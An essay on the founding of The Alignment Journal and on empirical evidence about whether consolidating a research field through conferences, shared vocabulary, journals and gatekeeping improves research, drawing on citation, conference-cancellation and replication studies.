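The four papers under review in October included a proof that any sufficiently capable general agent, whatever its values, must contain a model of its surroundings. Someone who trains chatbots to follow instructions may call that work alignment, but the editors would decline a paper on a new training method whose main merit was a better score. The organisers had called "AI alignment" "a broad and often contested label", and the journal's home page now instead describes its subject as understanding, predicting and steering AI systems.

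### What has appeared so far

On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit papers, after the editors had invited only selected authors in September. The journal's home page that day listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled, and no published papers. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but say the first ones will take longer. AAAI's alignment track took fourteen weeks to reach decisions.

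One of the four is an "anti-literature review" of 23 proposed ways of controlling a superintelligent AI, which concentrates on their limitations. The other three are mathematical. One works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even though no member is fully trustworthy. All four fit the announced scope, and most would probably be hard to get accepted at a conference that rewards better performance.

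### The argument over a main venue

The organisers argue for a main venue mostly because it would help outsiders judge the research. A funder or a mathematician from another department can't easily tell which of several thousand preprints are sound, and a journal with careful reviewers could sort them. A journal could also help researchers' careers, since universities count journal articles and mostly ignore forum posts. It could also give experts a reason to spend time on a difficult proof that would attract few comments online.

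The Alignment Forum's founders had argued that open discussion would be quicker and more thorough than a journal. The new journal's organisers listed ways it could do harm. It could become "a status-chasing bottleneck", in which people write for the editors' approval, or waste researchers' time and make good work harder to find.

Another drawback is that authors who publish in the Alignment Journal can't publish the same work at a conference. A doctoral student who wants a job in a computer science department may reasonably prefer NeurIPS, whose name hiring committees know. The editors have reduced this problem by following the policy of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which accepts substantially extended conference papers, though adding proofs omitted from the conference version isn't enough.

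The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research in economics and policy, doesn't publish the papers it evaluates, so authors can still submit them anywhere. David Reinstein, who runs it, co-wrote the October announcement with MacKinlay and others. The Alignment Journal's organisers also considered a looser arrangement, but thought that people respect a permanent published version more and that publishing one would lead readers to associate good papers with the journal.

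Roytburg and Miller propose venues where safety and ethics researchers have to deal with each other. The new journal gives these researchers no new reason to do so, since for now it declines most work on ethics and governance. It could still serve theorists well, because a panel of social scientists would have trouble checking a proof about agents and their models of the world.

The organisers have promised to publish data on turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue the journal only if researchers respond well. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes.

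## Does consolidation improve research? Experiments and statistical studies

The Alignment Journal's organisers plan to publish data that will help them judge how well the journal runs, but not whether its authors do better research than they would have without it. Nobody has tested that for any field. A proper test would give some research areas a name, a society and a journal, withhold them from others, and compare the two groups twenty or thirty years later.

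Economists and sociologists have instead studied parts of consolidation one at a time. Three economists estimated how many collaborations were lost when a hurricane forced the cancellation of a conference. Others have compared the vocabulary of abstracts, tracked the growth of subjects, and recorded what happened to a specialty after its leading scientist died. These studies all cover fields that already had journals and academic posts, so none tests the effects of founding a whole field. But they provide much better evidence than the histories do about a few of the ways shared institutions might help or harm research.

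### What counts as better research?

Most of these studies measure quality by counting citations, because databases make this easy for millions of papers. A citation is at least a sign that somebody noticed the work, but authors also cite papers to criticise them, to please a reviewer, or because everyone else cites them.

Less reliable findings can attract more citations. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) counted citations to published experiments that three large projects in psychology, economics and general science had tried to replicate. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers whose findings held up. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may relax their standards when a result is interesting.

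Replication also has limits as a measure of research quality. Most papers never get a replication attempt, and replication barely applies to a theorem or a historical argument. Researchers can build an excellent replication record by testing only what everybody already expects.

Review articles, which summarise a subject's literature, make citations still harder to interpret. Peter McMahan and Daniel McFarland found that papers usually lose citations after a review covers them, because later authors cite the review instead. A few papers that the review picks out as central gain attention. The papers that lose citations are no worse than before. McMahan writes that reviewers simplify new subfields in a way that helps the subfields "become established as legitimate fields". A review can therefore help a field consolidate while also changing the citation counts used to judge whether consolidation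 worked.

Novelty is another kind of quality. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited, but they took longer to get there and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A committee that judges papers by three years of citations and by journal names is therefore likely to undervalue them.

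A different measure, the disruption index, depends on whether later authors treat a paper as a new starting point:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If a = 10, b = 5 and c = 5, then D = (10 − 5)/20 = 0.25. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2025) object that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which makes later authors more likely to cite both a paper and one of its references. If this moves five papers from a to b, D falls to −0.25, although the original paper hasn't changed.

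Practical usefulness is the hardest kind of research improvement to measure, and it can conflict with the other kinds. Genetic toxicologists' routine tests protected the public, but some geneticists considered the tests hardly science.

### A cancelled conference and a randomised meeting

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so researchers could see who would have been there.

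Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the storm's cancellation of the 2012 APSA meeting to estimate how much collaboration a conference causes. People who go to the same conference often write together later, but they might have done so anyway because they work on similar things. Campos and colleagues compared the 2012 meeting with the three before it, then made the same comparison for a similar conference in the Midwest, which met every April and so had finished before the storm. For example, if the share of participants who later wrote with another participant fell by three percentage points at the APSA and by one point in the Midwest, the estimated effect of the cancellation would be a fall of two points. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both conferences.

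The data covered 17,467 academics. Around 15.6% of participants later wrote something with another person on the same programme, not counting those who had presented together. The cancellation lowered this by 2.4 points, or about 16%. The loss was among people from different institutions, since colleagues in the same department could meet without a conference. It was clearest among people whose papers were in the same theme, although this result weakened when Campos and colleagues included only people who had certainly planned to attend. The effect was small in absolute terms, as a simple comparison put the loss at 76 pairs of co-authors out of nearly nine million possible.

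Papers co-written by people who were due to meet in New Orleans also appeared in journals ranked on average five places lower than papers by co-authors who did meet at a conference. However, the number of papers each person published did not fall detectably, so the conference affected who worked together more than how much they published. Participants who missed the meeting seem to have found other co-authors, often within their existing circles.

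*The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), a companion article, tracks papers instead of people, matching 29,142 papers from the two conferences to later citations. Presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by about five percentage points, an increase of roughly 40%. This could happen because the audience hears of the paper, or because the author improves it after preparing a talk and listening to comments. De Leon and McQuillin tried to separate these explanations by checking who cited the papers. For established authors, some evidence indicated that the extra citations came from people in the same session, which suggests that the talk advertised the paper. For less experienced authors, the gain seemed to come from better or further developed papers.

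The storm provides strong evidence about the effect of missing one meeting in a discipline that had many others. The APSA covered 52 main themes, its members could meet again the following year, and some of them had attended the Midwest conference in April. The first conference of a new area might matter much more, because its participants have nowhere else to meet, or much less, because too few of them share a subject. The cancellation also stopped the job interviews held alongside the APSA's meeting, but Campos and colleagues found that the share of job candidates who obtained academic posts matched that of the years before and after.

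Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They persuaded the administrators of an $800,000 grant scheme for medical imaging to require every applicant to attend one of three evening events. The organisers assigned the 402 participants at random to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the rest walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

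| | Same room | Different rooms, same evening |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of researchers | 6,702 | 19,962 |
| Pairs that applied for a grant together | 19 | 33 |
| Share | 0.283% | 0.165% |

Boudreau and colleagues put the increase at 75%. Because rooms were assigned at random, people in the same room were not systematically more alike beforehand, so the design isolates the effect of a meeting better than the hurricane does. But any two people collaborate so rarely that the numbers are tiny. About 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together even if sharing a room had made no difference, so the estimate is based on about eight extra pairs. The reported uncertainty range is about 4% to 112%.

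Most of the extra pairs were close in subject. Of the pairs who applied together, 58% of those who had shared a room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 27% of those who had been in different rooms. Like the hurricane study, this suggests that a meeting mainly brings together strangers who already have a subject in common. Meetings may help an area consolidate without doing much to join two distant ones. The experiment ended with grant applications, so Boudreau and colleagues could not observe whether the projects were any good.

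A later experiment at a medical research symposium used electronic badges to record who met whom, and followed 15,817 pairs of scientists for six years. Pairs who met wrote on average 1.2 more papers together if their interests partly overlapped. Pairs who met and came from the same field cited each other between three and seven times less, possibly because they already knew each other's work or were competing. The best pairings for writing papers together are therefore not always the best for spreading ideas.

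The pandemic cancelled nearly every conference at once. *Loss of New Ideas* (2021) reports that in 2020 scientists formed fewer new collaborations on papers unrelated to COVID-19, and that the drop was larger in the second half of the year. This is what we would expect if conferences help scientists find collaborators, but laboratories and schools closed at the same time, so the missing conferences may explain only part of the drop.

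In computer science, conference committees also decide what gets published. Pham, Klamma and Jarke (2011), in *Development of Computer Science Disciplines*, note that a conference can reach a decision in about six months, while a journal needs at least a year, and that conferences also bring a community together. But organisers like their conferences to be "competitive", so they keep acceptance rates low. The best papers get in and the worst don't, but critics complain that for the large group in between, committees prefer safe technical advances to papers that explore new directions. Pham and colleagues also cite evidence that papers from the most selective conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery attract at least as many citations as papers in its journals. This doesn't answer the complaint, because the comparison leaves out papers that committees rejected for being too unusual.

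### Do shared words help?

A settled vocabulary should be one of the main benefits of consolidation, and implementation researchers have spent years trying to agree on one. Two large studies seem to disagree about whether precise words help.

In "Ambiguity and Engagement" (2018), Peter McMahan and James Evans estimated how likely each possible meaning of each word in an abstract was, given the words around it. They treated a word as ambiguous if the probability was spread over several meanings. They then checked whether the later papers that cited each article also cited each other. Papers citing articles with ambiguous abstracts tended to cite each other more. Their explanation is that readers have to work out what the author meant by an ambiguous term, and they engage with each other by arguing about it.

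The sample was huge, at around 1.1 million abstracts, but the effect was small. Chan (2021), in *increased word ambiguity in abstracts was associated with slightly lower modularity*, a set of reading notes on the study, observes that it was about a tenth the size of the effects of two other factors, including the number of disciplines involved. (Modularity is high when a network splits into groups that rarely cite each other.)

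Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola (2021) counted the specialist terms in the titles and abstracts of 21,486 articles about caves. Papers with a larger share of jargon had fewer citations. Those with more than 450 citations had almost no jargon in the title and very little in the abstract.

The two results are compatible because jargon and ambiguity differ. "Troglobite" is jargon with one exact meaning, an animal that lives only in caves, but most biologists would have to look it up. "Culture" is ambiguous, yet nearly every reader feels able to start reading a paper about it. In both studies, authors did better with words that outsiders thought they could understand. The studies also measured different outcomes. Martínez and Mammola counted how many papers cited an article, while McMahan and Evans measured how closely the citing papers were linked, so an article could do well on one measure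 and badly on the other.

Neither study was an experiment. Authors who write plain abstracts may have broader results to report, and a paper about one rare beetle would attract few readers however it was written. Caves are also an unusual subject because geologists, biologists and archaeologists all study them. Jargon can do more harm to a paper meant for all three groups than to a mathematics paper written for a few specialists.

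*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) supports that distinction with a broader comparison. It measures jargon across hundreds of subfields, including ordinary words that a subfield uses in a special sense. Jargon is associated with more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but nearly always with less influence on other fields. Most researchers use less jargon when they write for general journals, though biologists adjust less than computer scientists and engineers. A specialist vocabulary may therefore serve a field's members well while making their work harder for outsiders to use.

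More engagement doesn't necessarily mean better research either. *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* argues that academic incentives reward vague theories. A vague theory can seem to explain more than the evidence supports, and critics find it hard to refute. Researchers who build on it may cite each other constantly because they can't establish what they disagree about, and McMahan and Evans's measure would count this as a success.

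### When a field gets very large

Consolidation usually brings growth. Growth should bring more good ideas, but Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found that it may also make them harder to notice. They examined how the distribution of citations changes as a subject publishes more papers each year, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

Electrical and electronic engineering is their clearest example. When the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the field's citations. At 50,000 papers a year they received 3.5%, and at 100,000 they received 5.7%. With that growth, the share received by the less cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

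The leading papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared how each subject's fifty most cited papers ranked in one year and the next. The rank correlation was about 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year, so the order changed a great deal, and about 0.74 in a subject with 100,000.

Chu and Evans think the cause is overload. A reader who faces a few hundred new papers a year can weigh each on its merits, but one who faces tens of thousands falls back on well-known works. Reviewers do the same, because they find a paper easier to judge when it is related to a familiar one. New ideas then have too little time to gather support before the next batch arrives.

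The pattern is well supported, but the explanation is less certain. Subjects get larger as they get older, and researchers in an old subject may keep citing the same papers because those papers are right. Chu and Evans also found fewer disruptive papers in large fields. Petersen and colleagues' objection about longer reference lists applies to that result but not to the concentration figures, which don't depend on the disruption index. These findings don't show that a new area should stay small, because even the smallest subjects in the comparison were established ones, and many young areas publish fewer than 1,000 papers a year.

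A subfield can also grow while its findings circulate mainly among the same people and closely related topics. Kang's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, includes a study of about 28,500 subfields of biomedicine, in which those that grew this way were more likely to lose attention suddenly later. One example is research on stem cells in the adult heart, which attracted money and citations for years before other laboratories failed to confirm its main claims. Cancer immunotherapy, by contrast, had spread much more widely by the time it became fashionable. Counts of papers and citations can look the same for an insular subfield as for a consolidating one, and Kang's measure might help to tell them apart. However, the measure predicts how much attention a subfield will get, and some neglected subfields deserve more.

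### What gatekeepers keep out

In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?", Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens when a field loses its leader. They compared the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with those of similar scientists who lived. Few of the deaths were related to the state of the specialty, so the comparison comes close to an experiment.

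After a scientist died, their collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the specialty, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. Within roughly five years, these newcomers had made up the loss. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the star scientists were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so direct obstruction can't explain much of why outsiders had stayed away. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge a living leader. They also entered less often where the leader's circle was tight, with members who wrote together and cited each other, or where surviving collaborators controlled journals and funding. Consolidation tends to produce tight circles of this kind.

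The deaths also hurt the stars' co-authors. In an earlier study with Jialan Wang, Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5% to 8%. A field can gain from new entrants while the people already in it lose a source of ideas. The later study also can't show what would have happened if the stars had never led their specialties, since some of them might not have existed.

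Other evidence suggests that outsiders usually do badly. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025), in "The pivot penalty in research", compared each new paper or patent with its authors' previous work. The further researchers moved from what they had done before, the less impact the new work had, and this penalty has grown over five decades. It probably reflects both a lack of skill, since expertise takes years to acquire, and a lack of reputation, since readers may ignore a stranger. This finding is compatible with Azoulay's study, because the newcomers there were a select group who saw an opening at a particular moment.

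Economics has the best data on journal gatekeeping. Five general journals have dominated the discipline for decades: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. James Heckman and Sidharth Moktan (2020) studied the careers of economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010, comparing those who had published similar amounts elsewhere but different numbers of articles in the top five.

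| Articles in the five journals | Increase in the rate of receiving tenure, compared with none |
|---|---|
| One | 90% |
| Two | 260% |
| Three | 370% |

Departments could defend relying on the five journals if those journals reliably picked out the best work. Heckman and Moktan show that many articles in other journals collect more citations than a typical article in the five. Editors may also favour people they know. About a quarter of the articles in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, whose editors are based at Harvard, had Harvard authors. Heckman has a Nobel Prize and once edited the *Journal of Political Economy*, so he had little personal reason to criticise the five journals.

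The tenure figures are correlations, and a department may see merit in a candidate's work that citations miss. Favouritism is also hard to distinguish from good knowledge of someone's work. Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons (2014) studied changes of editor at 30 economics and finance journals. When an editor took over, colleagues at the same university published about twice as many papers in that journal as they otherwise did. But these papers received 5% to 25% more citations than others in the same issues. Editors may have used personal contacts to find good papers, although well-connected authors may also attract citations simply because of their connections.

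Economists could change how they judge candidates without breaking up their discipline. A dean who counts articles in five journals is using a shortcut, and Heckman and Moktan want committees to read candidates' work instead. The problem arises because economists agree so firmly on which journals matter that nobody has to read the work.

### Pfeffer against Van Maanen

Management scholars debated this in the 1990s with much less data. Jeffrey Pfeffer, whose 1993 warning to management researchers came up earlier in the history of strategic management, believed that a field's prospects depend on how far its members agree about theories, methods and which questions matter. He argued that this agreement reinforces itself. Where members agree, reviewers give consistent verdicts, students learn quickly what good work looks like, and people can divide up a project without first debating its foundations.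 Deans and funders give the field money and posts because it seems to know what it is doing. The money pays for more research, which strengthens the agreement.

Pfeffer accepted that some subjects are easier to agree about, but he thought much of the consensus in successful fields came from how they were organised, in particular from a fairly small elite who controlled journals and appointments and enforced common standards. He compared organisation studies unfavourably with economics and with the part of political science that had adopted economists' rational-choice models. He wanted a balance between the tyranny of one theory and an anything-goes approach, and thought his own field was much too close to the second.

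John Van Maanen, an ethnographer at MIT, replied to Jeffrey Pfeffer in a 1995 essay, "Style as Theory". He called Pfeffer's proposal the "Pfefferdigm" and thought it arrogant and mistaken about how science works. He argued that theories persuade partly through the way people write them. His example was the organisation theorist Karl Weick, whose essays are allusive and open-ended and state few testable propositions, but have influenced many researchers. An elite that enforced one model of good work would have turned Weick away, and other researchers would not have known what they had missed. Van Maanen also doubted that a field should choose its ideas by how well they impress a dean.

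Testing either position requires a measure of consensus. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* describes a search of more than four million articles for sentences that cite another work and express disagreement with it. These made up about 0.6% of citing sentences in the social sciences and humanities and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. Pfeffer would predict this order, but the figures may partly reflect how openly each field expresses disagreement, since a mathematician who finds an error can publish a correct proof without saying that a colleague was wrong. Other researchers have treated falling modularity in a citation network as a sign of growing consensus. McMahan and Evans interpret low modularity as engagement, which can include active disagreement, so the same result could support either position.

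Pfeffer's claim about money is plausible, and economics is consistent with it. But none of the studies here tests it, and causation may run the other way, since a rich field can pay for data that settle arguments. His claim about collaboration has more direct support. The cancelled meeting and the Harvard experiment both show that people need help finding partners and find them most easily when they already share a subject.

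Pfeffer's claim about faster progress has less support. In the specialties Azoulay studied, outsiders contributed new and influential work after a dominant researcher died, and more of them came where the remaining members were less closely connected. In the large fields Chu and Evans studied, researchers kept citing the same papers. Both findings are closer to what Van Maanen feared, but neither study measured agreement about theory, and close co-authors may still disagree about it. The economists Heckman and Moktan studied had the kind of elite that Pfeffer recommended, and the result was a promotion system that overlooks good work published outside five journals.

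The most direct evidence uses replication instead of citations. Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims about how particular drugs or chemicals change the activity of particular genes. They checked the claims against a large programme that measured thousands of such effects with one automated procedure. Among claims addressed by several papers, those from centralised communities, in which the same authors kept reappearing and used similar methods, were less likely to hold up than those from independent teams with varied methods.

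Agreement within the community therefore made errors harder to catch, as Van Maanen would have expected. But a drug's effect on a gene is much simpler to check than a theory of organisations, and the researchers could check it only because the testing programme's scientists had agreed in advance on a single way to run the test.
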